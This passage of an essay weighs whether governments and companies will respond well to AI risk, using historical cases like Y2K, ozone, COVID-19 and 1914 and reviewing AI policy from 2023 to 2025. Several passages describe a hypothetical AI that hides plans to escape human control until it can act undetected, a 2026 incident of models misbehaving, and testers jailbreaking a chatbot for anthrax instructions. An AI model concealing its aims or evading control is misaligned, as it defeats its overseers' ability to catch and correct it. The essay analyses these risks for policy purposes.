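Events since 2023 count against part of this argument. Yudkowsky predicted that heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles against worrying about human extinction when the last pieces of the technology were in place. But in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Officials who raise the subject today can cite the companies themselves, so they risk much less embarrassment than they would have in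 2017.

He was more accurate about the milestones. He imagined sceptics at a late stage of AI progress pointing out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI models now do both, and people still disagree about how close the most dangerous systems are and what to do about them.

An incident can create common knowledge even if people still disagree about when general AI will arrive. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress could demand action without settling that question. But people in a burning building know to go outside, while legislators who agree that AI is dangerous may still not know what law to pass. The fire alarm argument now gives more reason to expect confusion about what to do than to expect silence.

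Yudkowsky also doubted that a shock would make a poor institution competent. Under his "law of continued failure", a country careless enough to protect its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords won't fix the problem after thieves steal a hundred million passwords. A country able to respond well to the theft would probably have chosen better passwords.

### Does gradual progress help people prepare?

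Christiano thought that incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world that was already changing wildly and probably already alarmed. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that the economy might give little warning, because regulation and slow adoption could keep early AI from having much effect on output. For instance, designing a vaccine in an hour rather than a day hardly speeds its release if trials and approval take most of the time. He expected ordinary economic growth to continue until AI abruptly killed everyone.

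He also argued that an AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its abilities improve smoothly. A system that wanted to escape human control and could hide 95 percent of its plans would have good reason to wait, because the other 5 percent could give it away. Once it could hide everything, it would have good reason to act, and its operators would see a small improvement in ability followed by a complete change in behaviour.

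In July 2026 OpenAI's models misbehaved while people could still catch and contain them, which suggests that dangerous systems won't always wait to misbehave until people can't stop them. Yudkowsky had allowed for an early phase in which a system plots openly because it hasn't realised that it should hide. He expected its operators to train away the visible plotting, congratulate themselves and continue. Such an incident therefore helps people prepare only if they find and fix its cause.

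Yudkowsky's third objection was that alarmed institutions may still respond badly. He cited the pandemic, when governments were frightened but, in his view, neglected obvious measures such as building more vaccine factories. He also thought agencies might use an AI disaster to win bigger budgets and dominate their rivals, as he believed they had after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In an online exchange in 2025, he compared advanced AI to a dragon growing up in a city. The citizens can learn a lot from the dragon while it is young, but once it is strong enough to burn the city down, what they have learned must work the first time, even if the dragon takes ten years to mature. His critics replied that the young and adult dragon may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Slow progress helps people find out whether the two are alike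 only if they use the extra time to check.

### When do institutions succeed?

The problem with Yudkowsky's account is that it can explain almost any failure. Nearly every institution has some people with poor incentives, some knowledge outsiders can't verify and some habits that no one person can easily change. Yet planes rarely crash, and most tap water in rich countries is safe. A character in the book raises a version of this objection when he learns that Europe had approved Omegaven. If every political system is bad, he asks, what does the theory predict? Another character answers that different systems are bad in different ways. That is true, but it doesn't help forecast which of them will handle AI well.

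The book offers part of a better answer, because it shows that the law of continued failure has at least one large exception. Deaths from anaesthesia stayed at roughly the same rate for more than two decades, although researchers had studied the problem extensively. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists issued safety standards, and the death rate eventually fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. Patients often sued after a bad outcome, usually only one anaesthetist could be at fault, and ignoring the standards made it much easier for the patient to win. Anaesthetists therefore bore the consequences of their own mistakes, and anyone could check whether they had followed the standards.

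This suggests that institutions are likely to succeed when decision-makers suffer for failure, when outsiders can recognise good work, and when nobody is punished for moving first. For AI, this is a reason to prefer legal liability and independent tests to general appeals for caution. But people sometimes act well without such incentives. One reader of the book pointed to the scientists who challenged their fields' unreliable research, largely in their own time, before any major funder supported them.

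Some failures may also have simpler causes. In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson praised the book but wrote that in about two thirds of his own battles with bureaucracy, a single person could have solved the problem without giving anything up and chose not to. This is one computer scientist's impression of his own experience. If the pattern holds more widely, replacing one obstructive official may do more for AI safety than redesigning the agency.

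The first mechanism also has an unusual weakness in the case of AI. The official who kept fish oil from babies was in no danger herself, but an AI that escaped human control could kill regulators and chief executives along with everybody else. As Barnett observed, this gives them a selfish reason to be careful. But that reason does little to free a chief executive from a race. If she thinks that pausing alone would cut the risk of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point and would certainly lose her the lead, she may carry on even if she is quite afraid.

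### How much of the pessimism is about society?

The argument that AGI will lead to ruin may depend less on institutions failing than its critics suppose. In April 2023 Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied to Twitter comments by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety work. Bensinger's thesis is the title of his post, *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment, not about society*. Deployment here covers what people do with the first very powerful systems, including whether they can use them to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.

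Bensinger's reply implies that settling the question of sleepwalk bias would not persuade every pessimist. One who thinks that even a strong response would barely lower the risk has little reason to change her estimate on learning that such a response is likely. Arguments about engineering would be more likely to change her mind.

Bensinger acknowledged, however, that the topics are connected. How hard alignment is depends on what people need the AI to do, which depends partly on whether others would destroy the world if they had a similar system. The assumed speed of AI progress also matters. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, also by Bensinger, opens with the claim that once people can build AI with general scientific ability, it will probably far surpass human intelligence at once or very soon afterwards. If takeoff lasted years, that claim would be false and institutions would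 have much more opportunity to affect the outcome.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want governments to agree to stop everyone from building superhuman AI, and they are encouraged that the great powers avoided a nuclear war that many people had expected. Collier complained in *More Was Possible* that the book did not fully explain some of its premises.

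Yudkowsky and Soares seem to think that governments could stop the AI race if their leaders understood the danger, but won't do so by default. In the 2025 exchange about dragons, Yudkowsky dismissed the idea that today's society would search hard for every problem and wait for tested solutions before going on. Yet he and Soares campaign for a worldwide ban, which they would hardly do if they thought governments incapable of one. On their view, the people who are already worried have a great deal to do.

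### Where the two sides predict different things

Rising public concern no longer tells us much about who is right, since both sides can accept that people will notice AI. They differ about what happens next. Neither side has published a full list of forecasts, but their arguments imply roughly these:

| What to check | If people mostly underrate the response | If institutions are mostly inadequate |
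|---|---|---|
| Timing | Governments act on test results and near misses | Governments act after serious harm, often years late |
| Target | New rules address loss of control and catastrophic misuse | New rules address familiar harms or powers that agencies already wanted |
| Cost | Companies accept large losses while a rival carries on | Companies take cheap precautions and make costly ones conditional on their rivals |
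| Learning | The second incident of a kind meets a much better response | The same failure recurs for the same reasons |
| Persistence | Safeguards survive a quiet year and a change of government | Safeguards weaken when the news moves on |
| Rival states | Governments agree on limits and let others verify them | Each government waits for the other |
| Origin | People with no earlier interest in AI catastrophe start important measures | Important measures depend on people who were already worried |

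Some of these tests are harder to pass than others. Holding a hearing after an attack is easy, and even a badly run government will probably do it. It is much harder for a company to give up revenue while its competitor keeps selling, or for two hostile states to let each other's inspectors into their data centres. If companies and states repeatedly take such steps, the pessimists will have to explain why the usual mechanisms failed to stop them. The optimists won't be able to blame a lack of warning if no such steps follow even after several serious incidents.

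## What do earlier slow-moving dangers show?

Past dangers give a rough check on these predictions. All six in the table have come up in the debate about AI, and in each case someone warned of the danger years before the worst could happen.

| Danger | Early warning | Wide attention | Main action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-2000 computer fault | 1971 | 1996–98 | Repairs, mostly 1998–99 | Minor failures |
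| Ozone depletion | 1974 | 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone layer recovering |
| Climate change | 1965 | 1988 | Treaties of 1992, 1997 and 2015 | Emissions over 60 percent higher in 2024 than in 1990 |
| Financial crisis | 1998 | September 2008 | Bailouts in 2008, new rules from 2010 | Deep recession, then stricter regulation |
| COVID-19 | 2003, after SARS | February–March 2020 | Lockdowns from March 2020, vaccines from December | More than 7 million recorded deaths |
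| July 1914 | 1898 | 24 July 1914 | None that worked | Some 9 million soldiers killed |

The dates of the early warnings are partly a matter of taste, since anyone who looks hard enough can usually find an earlier one.

### The year-2000 fault and the preparedness paradox

To save memory, many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read the year 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in 1971, but hardly anyone in government took it up for 25 years. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) credits Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan with commissioning a study in 1996. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on the problem in December 1998, and the official running the American effort thought half of them didn't know why they were there. In June 1999, more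 than 170 countries sent delegates, and nearly all had started serious repairs.

Americans spent about $100 billion on the Y2K computer problem. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) estimated private spending worldwide at $200 billion. Among the worst failures in January 2000 were some late Medicare payments, an American spy satellite system that worked badly for a while, and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange.

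The officials who prepared for Y2K concluded that they had averted a crisis. But the economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K scare* (2005), called the spending on those preparations largely unproductive or at least misdirected. In a blog post, *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005), he pointed out that countries that had done almost nothing also came to no harm.

This disagreement is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which a successful response removes the evidence that it was needed. Suppose somebody in 1998 puts the chance that the danger is real at 0.5, and thinks repairs would prevent a real disaster nine times out of ten. After a quiet New Year in a country that made the repairs, she should lower her estimate only to 0.47, because she expected a quiet New Year either way. She can learn much more from a country that made no repairs. If such a country would escape a real danger only one time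 in ten, a quiet New Year there should lower her estimate from 0.5 to 0.09.

Quiggin was therefore right to look at countries that had done little. But few countries did nothing, and those that started late benefited from other people's work. According to the Center, repairing a line of business code cost one or two dollars in 1996 but only a few cents by the end, because programmers had written tools to do it automatically. Early starters had also found out which machines were safe to ignore. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies fixed their systems abroad, and that some countries simply turned their computers' clocks back. If all this help gave a late starter a 60% chance of escaping harm from a real fault, the quiet New Year lowers the estimate only to 0.38.

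Even after the Center adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, Sweden had spent about 160 times as much as Bulgaria. Cheaper tools could explain much of that gap, but hardly all of it. Parts of the danger were also much smaller than people had feared. In early 1999 engineers expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into industrial equipment to fail, but by the end of the year their tests suggested 0.001 percent. Most likely, the fault in accounting and payroll software was real, but the fear of widespread power cuts was mostly mistaken.

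Schubert counted the year-2000 computer bug as a disaster that people averted. To the extent that Quiggin is right, forecasters overestimated the bug rather than underestimating how people would respond to it, so the case is poor evidence of sleepwalk bias. It is better evidence against the more pessimistic accounts of institutions, because governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars before anyone had been hurt. They spent it without a good idea of how large the problem was. In a later essay, *Y2K*, Quiggin wrote that there had been almost no serious peer-reviewed research on that question, and that 25 years afterwards hardly anyone had changed their mind about the problem.

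### Ozone and climate

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but the rest of the industry kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent in a decade. Two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only halved the use of CFCs, though later amendments banned them.

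The ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), which summarises research commissioned from Jonah Sinick, suggests that policy-makers may have solved this problem surprisingly quickly, though it notes that people dispute whether they were quick enough. They signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after scientists first calculated that CFCs could deplete ozone, and before scientists had fully established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole.

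The treaty also discouraged free-riding. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 rich countries agreed to pay poorer ones to convert their factories. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had fought regulation for years but began to support international limits in 1986. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could also sell the substitutes.

Scientific advisers warned President Johnson in 1965 that carbon dioxide could change the climate, though MIRI notes that in the early 1970s people were still unsure whether pollution would warm the planet or cool it. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, reported substantial man-made warming, and by 2001 scientists had reached a strong consensus. Governments have signed three major climate treaties, but Chatham House, a London policy institute,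 judges that their commitments still fall short of what the problem requires.

A lack of warning or research can hardly explain why governments acted more vigorously on CFCs than on fossil fuels. Quiggin found it striking that governments had not acted vigorously on climate change despite extensive research, yet spent heavily on the Y2K computer bug, which scholars had barely studied. The CFC industry was small and had substitutes in sight, whereas almost the whole economy ran on fossil fuels. Much of the harm from warming also falls on poor countries and later generations, who have little say over the coal burned in rich countries.

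MIRI saw this as a reason not to draw too many lessons about AI from climate policy, because an AI catastrophe would also kill the policy-makers. That makes AI more like nuclear war, and Sinick found the record on nuclear war worrying. He thought leaders had made many poor decisions before and during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, even though their own lives were at stake. He called this a guess based on a shallow investigation.

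### The financial crisis and July 1914

In 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the US agency that oversees futures trading, proposed examining the unregulated market in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other asset. Senior officials opposed her, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of that market from the agency's oversight. In the 2008 financial crisis, these contracts helped spread the losses on bad mortgages through the financial system. MIRI cites an estimate that the crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion.

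Sinick called the case a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will handle AI well. Recessions hurt most businesses and workers, including powerful people, yet nobody prevented this one. Overconfident officials neglected unlikely disasters. Some of the risks also fell outside every agency's remit, so each official could assume that someone else was responsible for them. An AI that hacks a hospital from a rented data centre in another country could also fall outside every agency's remit.

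Once the 2008 financial crisis came, governments moved fast. Congress authorised $700 billion for bailouts within three weeks of the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and in 2010 it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a long set of new financial rules. Chatham House attributes the speed partly to existing central banks and finance ministries, which understood how a banking panic spreads. But Congress loosened the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018, and one of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in 2023. The Federal Reserve partly blamed its own lighter supervision.

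There was also an early warning about the First World War. In 1898, sixteen years before it began, the Warsaw banker Jan Bloch argued that modern rifles and artillery would turn a great war into a long stalemate that ruined everyone in it. Diplomats met at The Hague the following year and agreed to create a court of arbitration, but they did not agree to limit their countries' armies.

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne. For almost four weeks the crisis looked local. When Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July, the British cabinet was preoccupied with Ireland. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, read the text out the next day at the end of a meeting about Irish county boundaries. On 26 July he proposed a conference of four powers, but Germany declined. By 4 August all of Europe's great powers except Italy were at war.

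Generals in Russia and Germany had told their governments that whoever mobilised late might lose, so each country's precautions looked to its neighbours like preparation for an attack. Historians still disagree about whether the leaders blundered into the First World War or knowingly risked it. If some did so knowingly, greater awareness of the danger would have done little to stop them. An AI race in which each side fears being second is similar in some ways, though AI developers don't have to act within days.

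### The pandemic as a model of slow takeoff

*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, a May 2020 post by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, names three supposed advantages of a slow takeoff: people can learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all three advantages and that most institutions had wasted them.

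Governments had dealt with SARS, another coronavirus, in 2003, but the lessons applied poorly to COVID-19, which people could spread without feeling ill. Experts had predicted an outbreak of this kind for years, yet few governments stocked up on medical supplies. Western countries then had at least a month to build up tests and protective equipment while the virus spread in China, but most didn't. As late as March 2020, people were still calling it no worse than flu. Dismissing the danger seemed more prudent than calling for early action, which seemed like panic. Krakovna expected the same problems with AI, and concluded that without more competent institutions a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

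Several readers disputed the comparison. One thought that the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff, because the virus suddenly became relevant to most people, whereas AI would do a lot of visible work before it became dangerous. Krakovna replied that the scramble of 2020 was the best guide to a takeoff lasting months, and that the poor preparation before 2020 was the best guide to a slower one. She also doubted that familiarity with AI would alarm people, since somebody with a general-purpose robot at home might reason that it had never tried to take over the world.

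Another reader pointed out that most institutions acted on the pandemic within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough for a danger that takes years to develop. He also expected the causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI improved, so engineers could study them in weaker systems. He first argued that the pandemic had been hard because it posed new problems, but then conceded that governments had failed at old problems too.

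That concession matters because stockpiling masks is cheap and needs no new science. Krakovna's evidence about the years before 2020 is therefore stronger than her evidence about the weeks after the outbreak. In a later review of her post, she added that Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas, but that governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least at handling warnings like those they have seen before.

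Chatham House cites estimates that put the eventual toll at between 19.2 and 36.3 million excess deaths. Scientists developed vaccines far faster than for any earlier disease, and the vaccines sharply reduced the death rate.

### Slow-takeoff AI beside the six cases

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert applied his conditions to three of these cases. He thought the financial crisis was hard to observe, and he blamed low salience and free-riding for the poor response to climate change, and conflict for the war. The table extends this to every case, scoring each condition 0 if it was little obstacle to a good response, 1 if it was some obstacle, and 2 if it was a serious one.

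| | Speed | Observability | Salience | Conflict or free-riding | Technical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-2000 fault | 0: fixed date, years away | 1: date known, faulty machines unknown | 0: headline news by 1999 | 0: owners gained from their own repairs | 0: repairs became cheaper |
| Ozone | 0: damage took decades | 1: no visible hole until 1985 | 0: fear of skin cancer | 1: producers and poor countries resisted | 0: substitutes worked |
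| Climate | 0: damage takes decades | 1: early doubt about the trend | 2: harm comes later and elsewhere | 2: every country gains from others' cuts | 1: solar power got cheap, steel is still hard |
| Financial crisis | 1: grew for years, broke in weeks | 2: complex securities hid the risk | 2: rising prices pleased most people | 2: cautious banks lost business | 1: many causes at once |
| COVID-19 | 2: cases doubled within days | 1: spread without symptoms | 1: ignored, then dominant | 2: countries competed for supplies | 1: new variants, but good vaccines |
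| July 1914 | 2: twelve days from ultimatum to general war | 1: leaders expected a local war | 1: other business until late July | 2: each side feared mobilising last | 1: war plans were hard to halt |
| Slow-takeoff AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 or 2 |

AI scores 1 for speed. A slow takeoff lasts years by definition, but most of the visible change comes near the end, and a major law can take years to pass. AI also scores 1 for observability. Outsiders can test released models and have seen some of them misbehave, but developers keep many results private and a model may learn to hide its faults. On salience, people already worry about AI, but at elections it competes with prices and jobs, and a quiet year could make it a lower priority.

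Conflict gets a 2 because companies and countries fear falling behind. Technical difficulty is the most uncertain entry, since it depends on how often training removes misaligned behaviour rather than just hiding it.

Slowness alone has not been enough, since climate change scores 0 for speed and has still gone badly. The two successes differ from the four failures in salience and in conflict, and AI has the same conflict score as the failures. This counts against expecting a slow takeoff to be enough, though the ozone case shows that people can lower the conflict score. Before the treaty, a country lost business if it gave up CFCs alone, but the treaty then made countries lose trade if they refused to join.

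A similar agreement on AI would be easier in one respect, because training a frontier model takes so much money and so many specialised chips that only a few companies can do it, much as only a few made CFCs. It would be harder in another, because it would leave less room for cheating. A small CFC factory did little damage to the ozone layer, but a single careless AI developer might cause a disaster, and a careful country could not protect itself by closing its borders the way New Zealand did for a while against the virus.

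### Do disasters lead to lasting safety law?

Many people expect a warning shot to bring about the laws that argument could not. Political scientists have studied this since 1984, when John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term to sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that affect a definable place or group. The public and officials must also learn of them at nearly the same time. His book *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that some led to policy change and others did not.

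*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, cites the wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez as a disaster that led to policy change. It broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. American school shootings get as much attention but seldom change the law, because rival groups quickly offer opposing explanations and remedies. The time for action is short in both cases, and a single event often isn't enough. Governments tend to act after several similar events.

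Governments may pass many laws about a danger without addressing its cause. DeLeo and colleagues counted eleven federal laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. All dealt with relief, testing, treatment or flexibility in existing programmes, and none tried to prevent the next pandemic. Congress was still responding to the emergency, so it may be unfair to judge it on those months. But internationally, governments later adopted a Pandemic Agreement, and Chatham House finds that much of it is not binding.

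The response to bird flu was better in one way, because American officials had time to prepare and used it. The H5N1 strain infected people for several years from 2003, but never more than 120 a year, and it did not become airborne or cause a pandemic. During those years, officials revisited how they organised for health emergencies and who would be liable for vaccines. DeLeo and colleagues expect similar changes when the signs of a danger build up gradually, as they would in a slow takeoff. They expect those changes to prepare for the danger rather than remove its source.

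*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) reports the broadest test. It uses 85 countries' ratings of their own progress, on a scale from 1 to 5, on 22 measures against disasters, such as early warning and public education. Countries hit by unusually frequent or severe disasters in 2007–2011 did not improve their average rating more than other countries did between that period and 2011–2015. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Chile and Japan suffered comparably by their own historical standards, but Chile's average rating rose by 0.85 while Japan's hardly changed.

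In the same data, 63 of the 85 countries reported some improvement. Governments apparently improved without needing a catastrophe, contrary to what most pessimists would predict. However, the governments rated themselves, and a country that has just suffered a flood may rate itself more harshly. Earthquakes are also a familiar danger, and people might learn more from a first disaster caused by a new technology, though the study can't show whether they would.

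Severity may matter more at the local level. Oregon State University's *natural disasters must be deadly to prompt local climate policy change* summarises research on 15 episodes of extreme weather in the United States between 2012 and 2017, which found that deaths were necessary for such a change. If AI policy works the same way, a near miss that kills nobody could have little effect.

Responding successfully to one disaster can also leave people exposed to another. Thomas Birkland found that the American government focused on terrorism after September 2001 and let its ability to handle natural disasters decline, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's summary of his work, *Thomas A. Birkland*. Hurricane Katrina revealed this decline four years later. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, a government could similarly focus on hackers and neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

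### What six cases cannot prove

Two successes in six cases are too little evidence to conclude that institutions succeed a third of the time. Even if the six were a random sample, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 4 to 78 percent. But these are famous cases that people who write about AI picked because each seemed to make a point. Such a selection mostly leaves out disasters that officials quietly prevented and false alarms that everybody has forgotten.

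Another weakness of the scores in the table is that whoever assigned them knew how each case ended. Conflict looks decisive in 1914 because war broke out. If Germany had accepted Grey's proposal for a conference, the same rivalries might now look like a minor obstacle that diplomats overcame. It is just as easy to overstate what a disaster caused. *Timescape of disaster risk governance in contemporary Japan* questions the habit of pairing each disaster with one law, since both often grow out of changes that were already under way.

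A fair sample would start from a list written before the outcomes were known, such as the dangers named in official risk assessments and scientific academies' reports between 1950 and 2000. Researchers would draw perhaps a hundred at random, including those that came to nothing. One group would score the five conditions using only documents that predate the outcome. A second group, without seeing those scores, would record what institutions did and what happened. Experts in each field would estimate how bad things would have been if nobody had acted. To test for sleepwalk bias, the researchers would also need to collect what forecasters at the time expected institutions to do.

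With a hundred cases and the same success rate, the interval would narrow to roughly 24 to 43 percent. But the sample would still include no new technology capable of killing everyone, so anyone applying the result to AI would have to judge how much that difference matters.

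## How did governments respond from 2023 to 2025?

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next three years, AI models went from writing passable school essays to solving mathematical olympiad problems. Criminals used them for fraud and fake pornography, but no AI system caused anything like the disasters that safety researchers had warned about. This period is therefore a test of whether governments respond to visible progress before it has done much harm. At first, governments did more than most observers had expected. Politicians, chiefly in Washington, then undid much of that work, and by the end of 2025 two American states had passed a weaker version of it into law.

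### From ChatGPT to the White House

ChatGPT had about 100 million users within two months of its release. Italy's data protection authority blocked it at the end of March 2023 and let it return four weeks later, after OpenAI had added privacy notices and an age check. The authority could act quickly because European privacy law already gave it the power to do so. No Western regulator had a comparable power over a model that might help someone build a weapon.

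The US Congress held hearings, and in May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that the government should license the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 Congress had not passed a law on such models. Its best-known AI law of the period, the Take It Down Act, makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, including AI fakes.

On 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared, President Biden acted without Congress and signed an executive order on AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said the president had seen fake AI pictures of himself and his dog, had heard a computer clone a voice, and was impressed and alarmed.

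The order based its reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected those models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm (Federal Register, 2023). Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, those results had to include any tests of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to build, find and exploit software flaws, influence real events, or copy itself.

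The rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and to computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. A cluster of the reportable size would take nearly twelve days at full capacity to train a model at the main threshold, or about a month at a more realistic 40 percent. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the best model at the time, at about a fifth of the main threshold. Biden's officials were therefore writing rules for models that nobody had yet released, as one would expect if Barnett is right that people think ahead.

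But the reporting rules gave no official the power to stop a training run or a release. A company had to tell the government if tests showed that its model could help design a plague, but the rules still let it publish the model. So although the order was a government response to AI's dangers, it left safety decisions to the companies.

### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, so it shows only that governments were paying attention to the danger. The summit's most lasting product was a scientific review of AI risk, which Bengio has chaired ever since.

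That same week, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. The British one grew out of a government taskforce set up that spring, and the American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. At a second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments, and ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of such institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, but they cannot use the network to give orders to companies.

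The institutes mainly test models, ideally before release. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star, describes four experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused a plain request, they tried a custom algorithm. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also studies whether models can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them.

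Neither institute has a legal right to access companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to give the American institute early access to theirs, but a company that dislikes the results can decline to take part next time. Britain's Labour government came to office in 2024 promising binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The institutes still count as action, because governments hired people and built new tests. They can also find dangers that a company has missed, though they have to persuade the company to fix them.

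### Binding rules in Brussels and Beijing

The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, long before ChatGPT. Its drafters were thinking mostly about uses such as sorting job applicants or running medical devices. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the member states' governments added the chapter of duties on general-purpose models later, during negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on these models with codes of conduct, but the final text of July 2024 kept the duties.

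The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. No other European or American measure from these years gives officials that power over a frontier model. The duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

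China acted faster. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. Anyone offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion must first carry out a security assessment and file details of the system with the regulator. By the end of 2024, officials had registered 302 such services. Under standards issued in 2024, developers should test their models on at least 2,000 questions. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, pictures and sound.

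The Chinese regulator can keep a product off the market, which the American and British governments could not do. But its rules mostly concern what a model may output. The list of forbidden content begins with subversion and threats to national unity, and a model could pass every required question about politics and still be able to escape its operators' control. Chinese officials have acknowledged that danger. A government framework published in September 2024 discusses AI slipping out of human control, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration. But the framework is only guidance, and the State Council listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025. China therefore fits one of the pessimists' predictions fairly well, because its strictest rules extend powers that its agencies already had and wanted.

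### The retreat

The first large setback came in California. In August 2024 the state legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, to hire outside auditors every year, and not to release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The maximum fine would have been a tenth of the cost of the computing power used in training, which is at least $10 million for any covered model.

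Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although small specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't take into account whether a model was used in a risky setting. His objection about size had some merit, since four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at far lower cost. But the law Newsom signed in 2025 also covers only the largest models, so this objection can hardly have been decisive.

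Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. The Republican Party had promised to repeal it in its 2024 platform, and President Trump did so on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them. The repeal resulted from a change of president, not from a discovery that AI was safer than people had thought. Americans had elected Trump mostly for reasons unconnected with AI, and he could cancel the order on his own authority.

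In February 2025 governments met again, this time in Paris, at what the French hosts called the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not sign, and the British government complained that the statement contained too little on national security.

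That same week Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* reports that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at a conference in Munich and described a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Tom Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, saw the same shift in Britain as in Washington. The institute's later work gives little support for this view, since it still lists alignment and control among its research areas and asks how people could oversee a model that is somewhat misaligned. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this as a break with regulation. But CAISI kept testing models for cyber and biological dangers, and its work,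 like that of the British institute, changed less than the new name suggested.

The attempt to bar state AI laws was potentially much more serious. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. With no federal law, the ban would have left frontier developers with almost no binding safety rules in their own country. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

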